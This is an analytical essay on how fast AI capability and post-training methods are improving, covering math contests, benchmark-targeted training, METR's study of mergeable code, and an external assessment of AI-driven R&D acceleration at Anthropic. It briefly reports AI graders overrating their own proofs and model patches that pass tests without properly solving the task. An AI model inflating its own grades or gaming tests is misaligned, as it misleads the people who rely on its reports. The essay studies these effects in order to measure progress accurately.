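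Scores on contests that require written proofs rose even faster. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. GPT-5.4 came out in the same month as the contest, so exposure to the problems is unlikely to explain its score. Easier problems couldn't explain a rise of 90 points either. However, six problems are far too few to rank models that score this highly.

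MathArena graded the 2026 olympiad solutions itself. A panel of three AI models marked each proof, and then people reviewed the marks. Some models scored their own proofs too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after human review, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 58.9%, compared with 47.0%. GPT-5.4's marks for its own proofs were within a point of the final ones. A near-perfect score from an AI grader alone would therefore be weak evidence, but people checked these scores.

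The best confirmation comes from a contest's official jury. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, agreed to mark six sets of solutions that they knew AI had written. A DeepSeek model working with a proof-writing program scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

The 2025 IMO shows how little a single contest can reveal about the best models. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that about a tenth of human contestants won gold that year. Because the two scores were equal, the contest couldn't show whether either company was ahead. Google's model earned full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* accounts for the difficulty of individual problems and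 describes the result as a modest step beyond what earlier models could nearly do.

MathArena has responded with harder tests. One of them, Apex, consists of 12 contest problems from 2025 that every model tested that August had failed. By May 2026, the best score was 80%. Part of that rise may come from how the problems were chosen. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will usually fail it on a single attempt, so a set chosen for failures includes some problems that the old models would occasionally have solved. Anyone using Apex to measure progress should re-run the old models instead of assuming that they score zero.

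MathArena also takes questions from the latest research papers and updates them every month. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of these correctly, so the test can still measure some further progress.

### From contest scores to a rate

Saturation is a much smaller problem for small open models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, AIME and HMMT are now mainly useful for testing these models and measuring the effect of new training methods. One example is *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents by distillation, which uses the 33 problems from HMMT February 2026 as one of its tests.

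To measure a rate of progress, researchers could train copies of one open base model with an old recipe and a new one, each at several compute budgets. They would fix both recipes and their data before the contest, then test every model on the new problems with the same token limit. Suppose the results are as follows.

| RL compute | 2024 recipe | 2026 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30% | 40% |
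| 4 units | 40% | 50% |
| 16 units | 50% | 60% |

The new recipe reaches 40% or 50% with a quarter of the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4x. Over two years, that is 2x a year.

This design avoids several obstacles to measuring progress. The researchers know how much compute they used, both recipes use the same base model, and neither recipe can have included the test problems. Differences in difficulty between years don't matter either, because the researchers test both recipes on the same contest.

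The small number of problems is still a serious weakness. At 4 units of compute, the old recipe solves 12 of 30 problems and the new one solves 15. Even if the new recipe solves everything the old one does, its 10-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 11 points. Since 10 points are worth a factor of 4 in compute, the gain could be from 0.9x to 18x. With 300 problems and the same pattern of results, the range would be 2.5x to 6.4x, or about 1.6x to 2.5x a year. Chance differences between training runs would widen both ranges somewhat.

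The four answer-only contests that MathArena used in 2025 supplied 130 problems, so collecting 300 at that pace would take more than two years. Software tasks accumulate faster. Harbor, a site that hosts tests for AI agents, offers 860 SWE-rebench tasks sorted by month, each with its software environment set up. But small models may solve too few of them to give a useful curve. In spring 2025, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only 3.2% of SWE-rebench's fresh tasks.

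Researchers also can't use a new contest to learn companies' private recipes or to tell whether the gain depends on scale or the target score. They would still have to tune the old recipe fairly and decide how to count the compute behind any distilled data.

Even if all of this is done well, the 2026 recipe might win only because its training data contains more contest-style problems. Freshly dated problems keep the exact test questions out of the training data, but the model may still have trained on many similar ones.

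## Does training aimed at benchmarks inflate the measured rate?

Training aimed at benchmarks probably inflates the measured rate of progress, but nobody knows by how much. In an experiment with 56 open models, newer models scored far higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The gap disappeared once every model had been trained on the same kind of task. But reasoning models have improved on so many different benchmarks that training for a few kinds of test is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

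### Practising for the test

In benchmark-targeted training, a model trains on tasks that resemble the benchmark, but not on the test problems or close copies of them. Testing on new problems exposes contamination but not targeting, because a model that has practised a skill will also do well on new problems that need it.

Checks of the training data have the same limit. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This can catch a paraphrased test problem, but it isn't meant to remove every task that exercises the same skill, since that would defeat the purpose of the training set.

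Developers can end up targeting benchmarks without trying to. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task suits RL only if it is "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but they can't all go through Amazon's real checkout, and nobody can replay the founding of a company. Benchmark designers want the same two properties because they need to score many models automatically under identical conditions. The RL environments that companies spend billions on therefore tend to resemble benchmarks.

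Developers can also target benchmarks before post-training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. The researchers train a small classifier to recognise the best matches, then keep the top-scoring 10% of the text.

A model trained on programming may have become better at programming, so a higher coding score may be accurate. The score is misleading if someone treats it as evidence of equal progress in other work, or if the model has mainly learned the format of the test.

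Training aimed at benchmarks inflates the measured rate of progress only if its effect on scores grows over time. Suppose an old model scores 40% and a new one scores 60%. If practice for this kind of test added 5 points to each score, the 20-point difference is unaffected. But if it added 5 points to the old score and 15 to the new one, only 10 points of the difference came from other sources. If each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 10 points, an analyst would report a gain of 100x when the gain without the extra practice was 10x.

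### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed correcting for this by fine-tuning all the models in a comparison on the same large set of relevant tasks before testing them. Models already trained on such tasks should gain little, while the others catch up.

They tried it on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using MMLU and GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

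A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the score, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Models start to do better than guessing at compute c, and α is how fast the score rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

θ, the difference in score between newer and older models, was initially about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, improved older models much more than newer ones. The remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

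Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the practice only to copies of older models, which produced a lead much like that of the newer models. In the second, they changed the question format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually test which answer a model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large one when the questions were changed to multiple choice. When MMLU was changed from multiple choice to the continuation format, the lead disappeared. Memorized answers should help in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable.

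This is strong evidence for MMLU. GSM8K is a harder case because solving a problem in several steps is much closer to the ability the test is meant to measure.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score at each level of compute, with and without the newer models. When all models had equal practice, the area between the two curves was a sixth as large. The area combines benchmark points and compute, so this doesn't mean the yearly rate was six times too high. But it casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 2x to 5x a year, which compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b and relies on MMLU. GPT-3 had probably practised multiple-choice questions far less, so the format may explain part of its lower score.

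Giving every model the same practice can also remove real progress from the measurement. One of the two mathematics datasets dates from 2024, so the older models practised on data that didn't exist when their developers trained them. If better data counts as progress, as it usually does, the method gives older models some of the progress that researchers want to measure. The results are therefore better evidence of the source of the newer models' lead than of its "true" size.

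Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal practice. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Unequal practice therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the experiment ranked models rather than measuring a rate of progress.

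### Equal practice for reasoning models

Practice material is harder to choose for reasoning tests. AIME, for example, has no official training set, and the choice of material affects the results. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on which of several datasets supplied its 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

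They replaced the fine-tuning with two short stages of RL. In the first, the model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format. In the second, it practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for attempts that match its most common answer. Models that practised on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from training on the test questions themselves.

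The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other groups had made from it by fine-tuning or RL. Those groups had reported scores that were, on average, about 27% higher than the original's. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. DeepSeek's distilled version, however, kept a consistent advantage, which fits the re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, where learning from stronger models gave the most reliable gains.

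The 27% may overstate how much progress disappeared, because published scores for the original model are often too low. Qwen2.5-Math is also the model whose MATH-500 score rose even with random rewards. Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with some Llama models, so Qwen's peculiarities probably don't fully explain it.

The practice in this experiment was itself RL, so the result shows that brief, targeted RL can match many published recipes on these tests. It can't show that RL as a whole adds nothing. The experiment also didn't cover the leading companies' models, whose RL training is far longer and includes many more kinds of task.

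The method also helped on a test of clinical diagnosis, where base models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after practice. An unfamiliar test can therefore make an older model look much less capable than it is, and so exaggerate the improvement in later models that have had practice.

### Passing tests and writing usable code

If companies train models mainly to pass automatic checks, scores on those checks may rise faster than the quality of the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (95% interval ±19 points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its proposed code changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

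Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had missing documentation or formatting problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time that the original tasks took. The model had therefore done much of the work. The sample is too small to give a reliable acceptance rate.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. It is the source of the 24-point gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions, and it covers five models and 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an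 adjusted rate of 50%.

For the rate of progress, it matters whether the gap is growing. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the data. Standard errors follow the ± signs.

| Data | Automatic score minus maintainers' score | Extra yearly growth in automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 ± 2.7 points | 9.6 ± 5.5 points |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 ± 2.2 points | 15.5 ± 4.6 points |
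| Only models that led when released, adjusted | 20.6 ± 3.0 points | 4.1 ± 12.1 points |
| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 23.3 ± 4.1 points | 21.4 ± 7.6 points |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | 18.3 ± 4.6 points | −12.1 ± 10.0 points |

The two scores differ greatly in every row. The difference in growth is much less certain, and for scikit-learn the maintainers' score rose faster. METR rightly treats this as only weak evidence that automatic scores exaggerate the rate.

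The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, more patches passed the tests, but many of the additional ones had poor code quality, so acceptance barely rose. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Acceptance can therefore lag behind test scores in one release and catch up in the next.

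Even a growing gap wouldn't prove that companies had targeted the benchmark. Tests don't check readability or project standards, so some gap would exist without targeting. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

Automatic scores can also be too low, because some tests reject valid solutions, as OpenAI found in its audits. In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks and found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of them, but with so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be almost 20%.

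### More code, but not as much more software

Data from working developers show a similar contrast between activity and results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

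It would be wrong to conclude that most of the improvement in coding models is an illusion. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and release the product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a is the amount of AI work, h is the amount of human work and both matter equally, the standard formula for output with this elasticity is

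output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If h stays at 1, raising a from 1 to 2.8 (a 180% increase) raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are just an illustration, but the calculation shows that human bottlenecks could produce a gap this large even if the models' coding ability had improved as much as benchmarks suggest.

Demand also matters, because better models can't make people spend more time using apps. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Habits can also distort commit counts, since a developer who starts saving work in smaller steps makes more commits without producing more software.

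*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect on activity. It uses a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of such functions in the United States, and that AI use raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The two studies cover different developers, tools and periods, so the difference between 3.6% and 180% can't be read as a disagreement about how good the models are. The difference is still a good reason not to infer the rate of post-training progress from either figure.

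### How broadly reasoning models have improved

In Epoch AI's comparison, reasoning models scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks, and by more than 5 points on most of them. This suggests that companies did more than teach their models to pass a few popular tests, since that alone should have left other scores flat. The gains extended beyond mathematics and code. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, which involves images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 had probably used more training compute.

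This is good evidence that reasoning training has broad benefits, but the 90% figure is a share of benchmarks, not of useful work. As Ho and Berg acknowledge, most benchmarks consist of closed, easily checked tasks, which suit reasoning models best. Some of the improvement also comes from longer thinking.

Scale AI's head of product for RL environments is less optimistic, telling Kantrowitz that RL generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations". His company sells specialised environments, so it benefits if customers believe each kind of task needs a new one. He also said that laboratories increasingly focus on different areas, such as coding or business software. If so, a benchmark that matches one laboratory's focus will overstate how good its post-training methods are in general.

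In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho makes only a slight correction for targeting because models generalise to some extent, but he says he can't be more precise. His central figure could be several times too high. Suppose scores rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the measured rate is Ho's best guess of 10x a year. If a fifth of the yearly rise in scores comes from increased targeting, the rate without it is 10^0.8, or about 6.3x. If half does, the rate is about 3.2x. Progress would still be fast at either rate, so Ho's general conclusion is reasonable.

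### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure the inflation by testing old and new models on private tasks of a kind that no laboratory trains on. Suitable tasks would be hard to check automatically or repeat thousands of times, such as advising a particular small business or planning a study with incomplete information. Experts would score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

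A smaller gain on unfamiliar tasks wouldn't prove targeting, because those tasks might be harder to improve on, or human judges might reward different qualities. The researchers would need a second private set, also scored by people, of tasks that laboratories do train on, such as software repairs. If the newer model's gain were equivalent to 10x the compute on the repairs and 3x on the unfamiliar tasks, neither memorized answers nor the switch to human judges could explain the difference, and targeted practice would be the most likely cause. Testing several kinds of unfamiliar task would make the result more convincing, since any one kind might improve slowly for reasons unrelated to targeting.

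The hardest part would be confirming that no laboratory trains on the unfamiliar tasks, because companies keep their environments secret. Testing a private model also means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. The researchers would need either a binding promise that the company won't train on the tasks or a new set for each round, with the older models re-tested on it.

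## Can a speed-up in overall progress be credited to post-training?

Leading models began to improve at least twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and post-training probably deserves much of the credit. Anthropic's own models sped up about a year later, but the cause is disputed. METR, which has seen the company's internal data, thinks most of the current speed-up comes from using AI to do research. Another explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) later than OpenAI did. Even if RL caused both speed-ups, we couldn't calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from them, because a company can also improve its models faster by moving more compute into RL.

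People who credit post-training usually do so because progress in capability appears to speed up around the time a new kind of training arrived. This argument works only if the speed-up is real and nothing else important changed at the time.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the speed-up is real using four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

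The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so they judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early data, checked it mainly against the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated.

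On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. The conclusion held when the researchers kept only record-setting models and when they used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But on any single measure, several other upward-bending curves did about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

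That is strong evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker evidence about its cause. Epoch AI warns that within a few months, developers used more RL, their models began to write out their reasoning, and inference compute grew. Nearly all leading models since then have been reasoning models, so sorting models by type is almost the same as sorting them by date. If developers also improved their data that autumn, the pair of lines would make the resulting gains look like an effect of reasoning.

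The jump and the steeper slope may also have different causes. A single invention can produce a jump, such as the roughly tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning training, but a steeper slope needs something that keeps growing. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 index points, and a company increases its RL compute tenfold every year. The index then rises by an extra 5 points a year, even if the training method never changes.

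*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, relies on this mechanism. It predicts that the faster growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute and companies can no longer multiply it cheaply. A slowdown then would suggest that companies had been gaining mainly from more RL rather than better RL.

WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures without a speed-up, as a single straight line fitted it best. Its rules allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply. One would expect this pattern if RL caused the speed-up, but limits on attempts and tools also restrict how much inference compute a model can use, so longer thinking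 could explain it too. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year of models before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

People with inside information could in principle separate causes that outsiders can't. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

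Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what the team saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and RL. Anthropic therefore has at least some figures, which outsiders lack, for how much more efficient its RL has become.

METR measured overall progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR settled on a speed-up of about 2x for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

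The estimate depends considerably on which models and methods METR used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range across alternative analyses, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an earlier figure from Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 technical report.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
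| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7x |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9x |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4x |

The unreleased models matter because outsiders can't test them. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could still describe the data as a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate.

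METR says the lower figure of 1.4x may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low starting rate inflates the speed-up even if the recent scores are right. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up is 1.9x. If a normal rate for the earlier period was 13 points a year, the speed-up relative to that rate is only about 1.5x.

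### More compute, or compute moved to RL?

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing training compute faster than before. If this is right, everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9x. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year, with 5 of them from growth in compute, and now rises by 19, with growth in compute still adding 5. The contribution from all other sources has then risen from 5 points to 14, or 2.8x. If compute had originally accounted for only a quarter of the progress, the other sources would have sped up 2.2x.

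Those other sources include pretraining methods, RL methods, data, longer thinking and a change in how Anthropic divides its compute. In the next example, total compute still grows 3x a year, but Anthropic shifts more of it to RL.

| Year | Total training compute | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 3 | 900 | 450 | 450 |

RL compute grows 6x in one year and 15x in the next. If the models benefit more from RL than from further pretraining, their progress could speed up even if total compute grows no faster and the RL recipe doesn't improve. METR saw compute figures for each area and may have ruled this out. But Bot Mutiny notes that the public report has no acceleration figures for individual stages of training, so outsiders can't check.

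### How much of the speed-up comes from AI assistance?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and stresses that this is very uncertain. If the contributions add, AI use accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

The public evidence for this share is thin. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier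 Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic's code output provides another estimate. The company reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased code changes far more than software releases. Doubling researchers' output also wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments still need compute.

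The 80% therefore rests mostly on METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't see. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up before the assessment. That is one reason to take the figure seriously, since the team is less likely to have found a speed-up only because it was looking for one.

Even a precise figure for AI assistance wouldn't show how much post-training improved, because researchers can use Claude to build RL environments, repair pretraining code or filter data for either stage. To measure the rate of post-training progress, we would need to know which part of the training improved and by how much, and the 80% only describes how Anthropic did the work.

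### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

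Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes exactly would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

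The concern is reasonable, because a competitor who learned that Anthropic had gained far more from RL than from pretraining would know where to put its own money. But outsiders need that same comparison to measure post-training progress. Without it, they can't check whether RL became more efficient or Anthropic just did more of it, or whether the redacted evidence supports METR's 80%.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Data on algorithmic efficiency in RL would have the same problems as public data, such as performance ceilings that differ between recipes and gains that change with scale.

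Anthropic's public account isn't a safe substitute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

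### Did large-scale RL just arrive later at Anthropic?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. When the companies are considered separately, the 2024 bend comes from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and set the industry's pace for a while. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor of about 2. This increase is visible in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, without AECI or unreleased models.

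On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale RL. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak then. If AI assistance had since doubled the pace of research on top of the gains from RL, a leading company should now be progressing at about four times the original rate, but the index doesn't show this.

OpenAI's figures give this argument some support. The company internally estimates a rise of 16.4 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's public figure of 14. The internal figure is about 17% higher, which is far from a second doubling. The two figures may cover different models or dates, so even the 17% difference may not be a real increase in pace. Neither figure separates post-training from the rest of development.

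The timing of AI assistance also makes RL a more likely cause of the bend in late 2025. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic before Mythos was announced. If engineering takes half of a project's time, a 1.4x speed-up in engineering makes the whole project only about 1.17 times as fast, which is too little to double the pace of progress. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

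The case for RL has two weaknesses. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reasoning training, came out in February 2025, months before Anthropic's trend steepened, so the explanation requires a large increase in RL later that year. Anthropic hasn't published the compute figures that would confirm one. Second, the similar size of the two speed-ups is only weak evidence that they had the same cause, because METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5x to 2.8x and, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, the public data are sparse and noisy.

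Both explanations can be partly true. Anthropic could have sped up in late 2025 by scaling RL, then kept up the faster pace in 2026 with growing help from AI. AI could also have made it easier to scale RL, for example by writing training environments. But the strong versions of the two explanations conflict. If 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI assistance, then without that assistance Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. If RL explains the whole speed-up, Anthropic would still be progressing close to twice as fast as before without AI assistance.

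More data could help separate the two causes. A late start to large-scale RL should bend the trend once and leave it roughly straight until more RL becomes too expensive. Growing AI assistance should make the trend steeper as the assistants improve. The public scores since the bend look roughly straight to nostalgebraist. But METR's summary, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. One year of scores is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The two causes together fit the available evidence better than either does alone, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much each contributed.

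### What companies would need to disclose

Even if researchers measure the slope of an index of finished models precisely, they can't use it to isolate the contribution of post-training, because the base model, the recipe, the amount of RL and the thinking time all change together. Outsiders could separate these changes if companies published the RL compute behind each model, the results of old recipes on new base models, and the results of new recipes at the old scale.

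Suppose a company released one model in 2025 and another in 2026, and tested the combinations in between with the same limit on thinking.

| Base model | Recipe | RL compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2025 | 10 units | 40% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 10 units | 50% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 100 units | 60% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 10 units | 60% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 100 units | 80% |

Companies normally publish only the scores in the top and bottom rows, so outsiders see a rise of 40 points. If outsiders also had the RL compute figures, they would know that the company had increased RL compute tenfold and that they couldn't safely credit all 40 points to better methods.

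The second and third rows come from running the old recipe on the new base model. The better base model adds 10 points, and ten times as much RL with the old recipe adds another 10. The remaining 20 points come from the new recipe at the new scale. OpenAI's chart of base-model loss can't replace these runs, because models with the same loss may respond differently to RL.

Running the new recipe at the old scale fills in the fourth row and shows whether the gain depends on the budget. With 10 units, the new recipe reaches 60%. The old recipe needs 100 units to do the same, so the gain is 10x. With 100 units, the new recipe reaches 80%. The old recipe would need 10,000 units to match that if it kept adding 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget, so the gain would be 100x. The 10x figure corresponds to Davidson's comparison at the previous year's budget, which is the comparison that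 matters for forecasting progress without more hardware.

A company could limit the cost of the extra runs by using smaller models. It should publish the complete curves and say what it counts as RL compute.

These results would not require a company to publish its recipe. An evaluator with METR's level of access could confirm the runs in private and release only the scores and compute ratios. Anthropic may object even to that, since it asked METR to leave out estimates of algorithmic progress.
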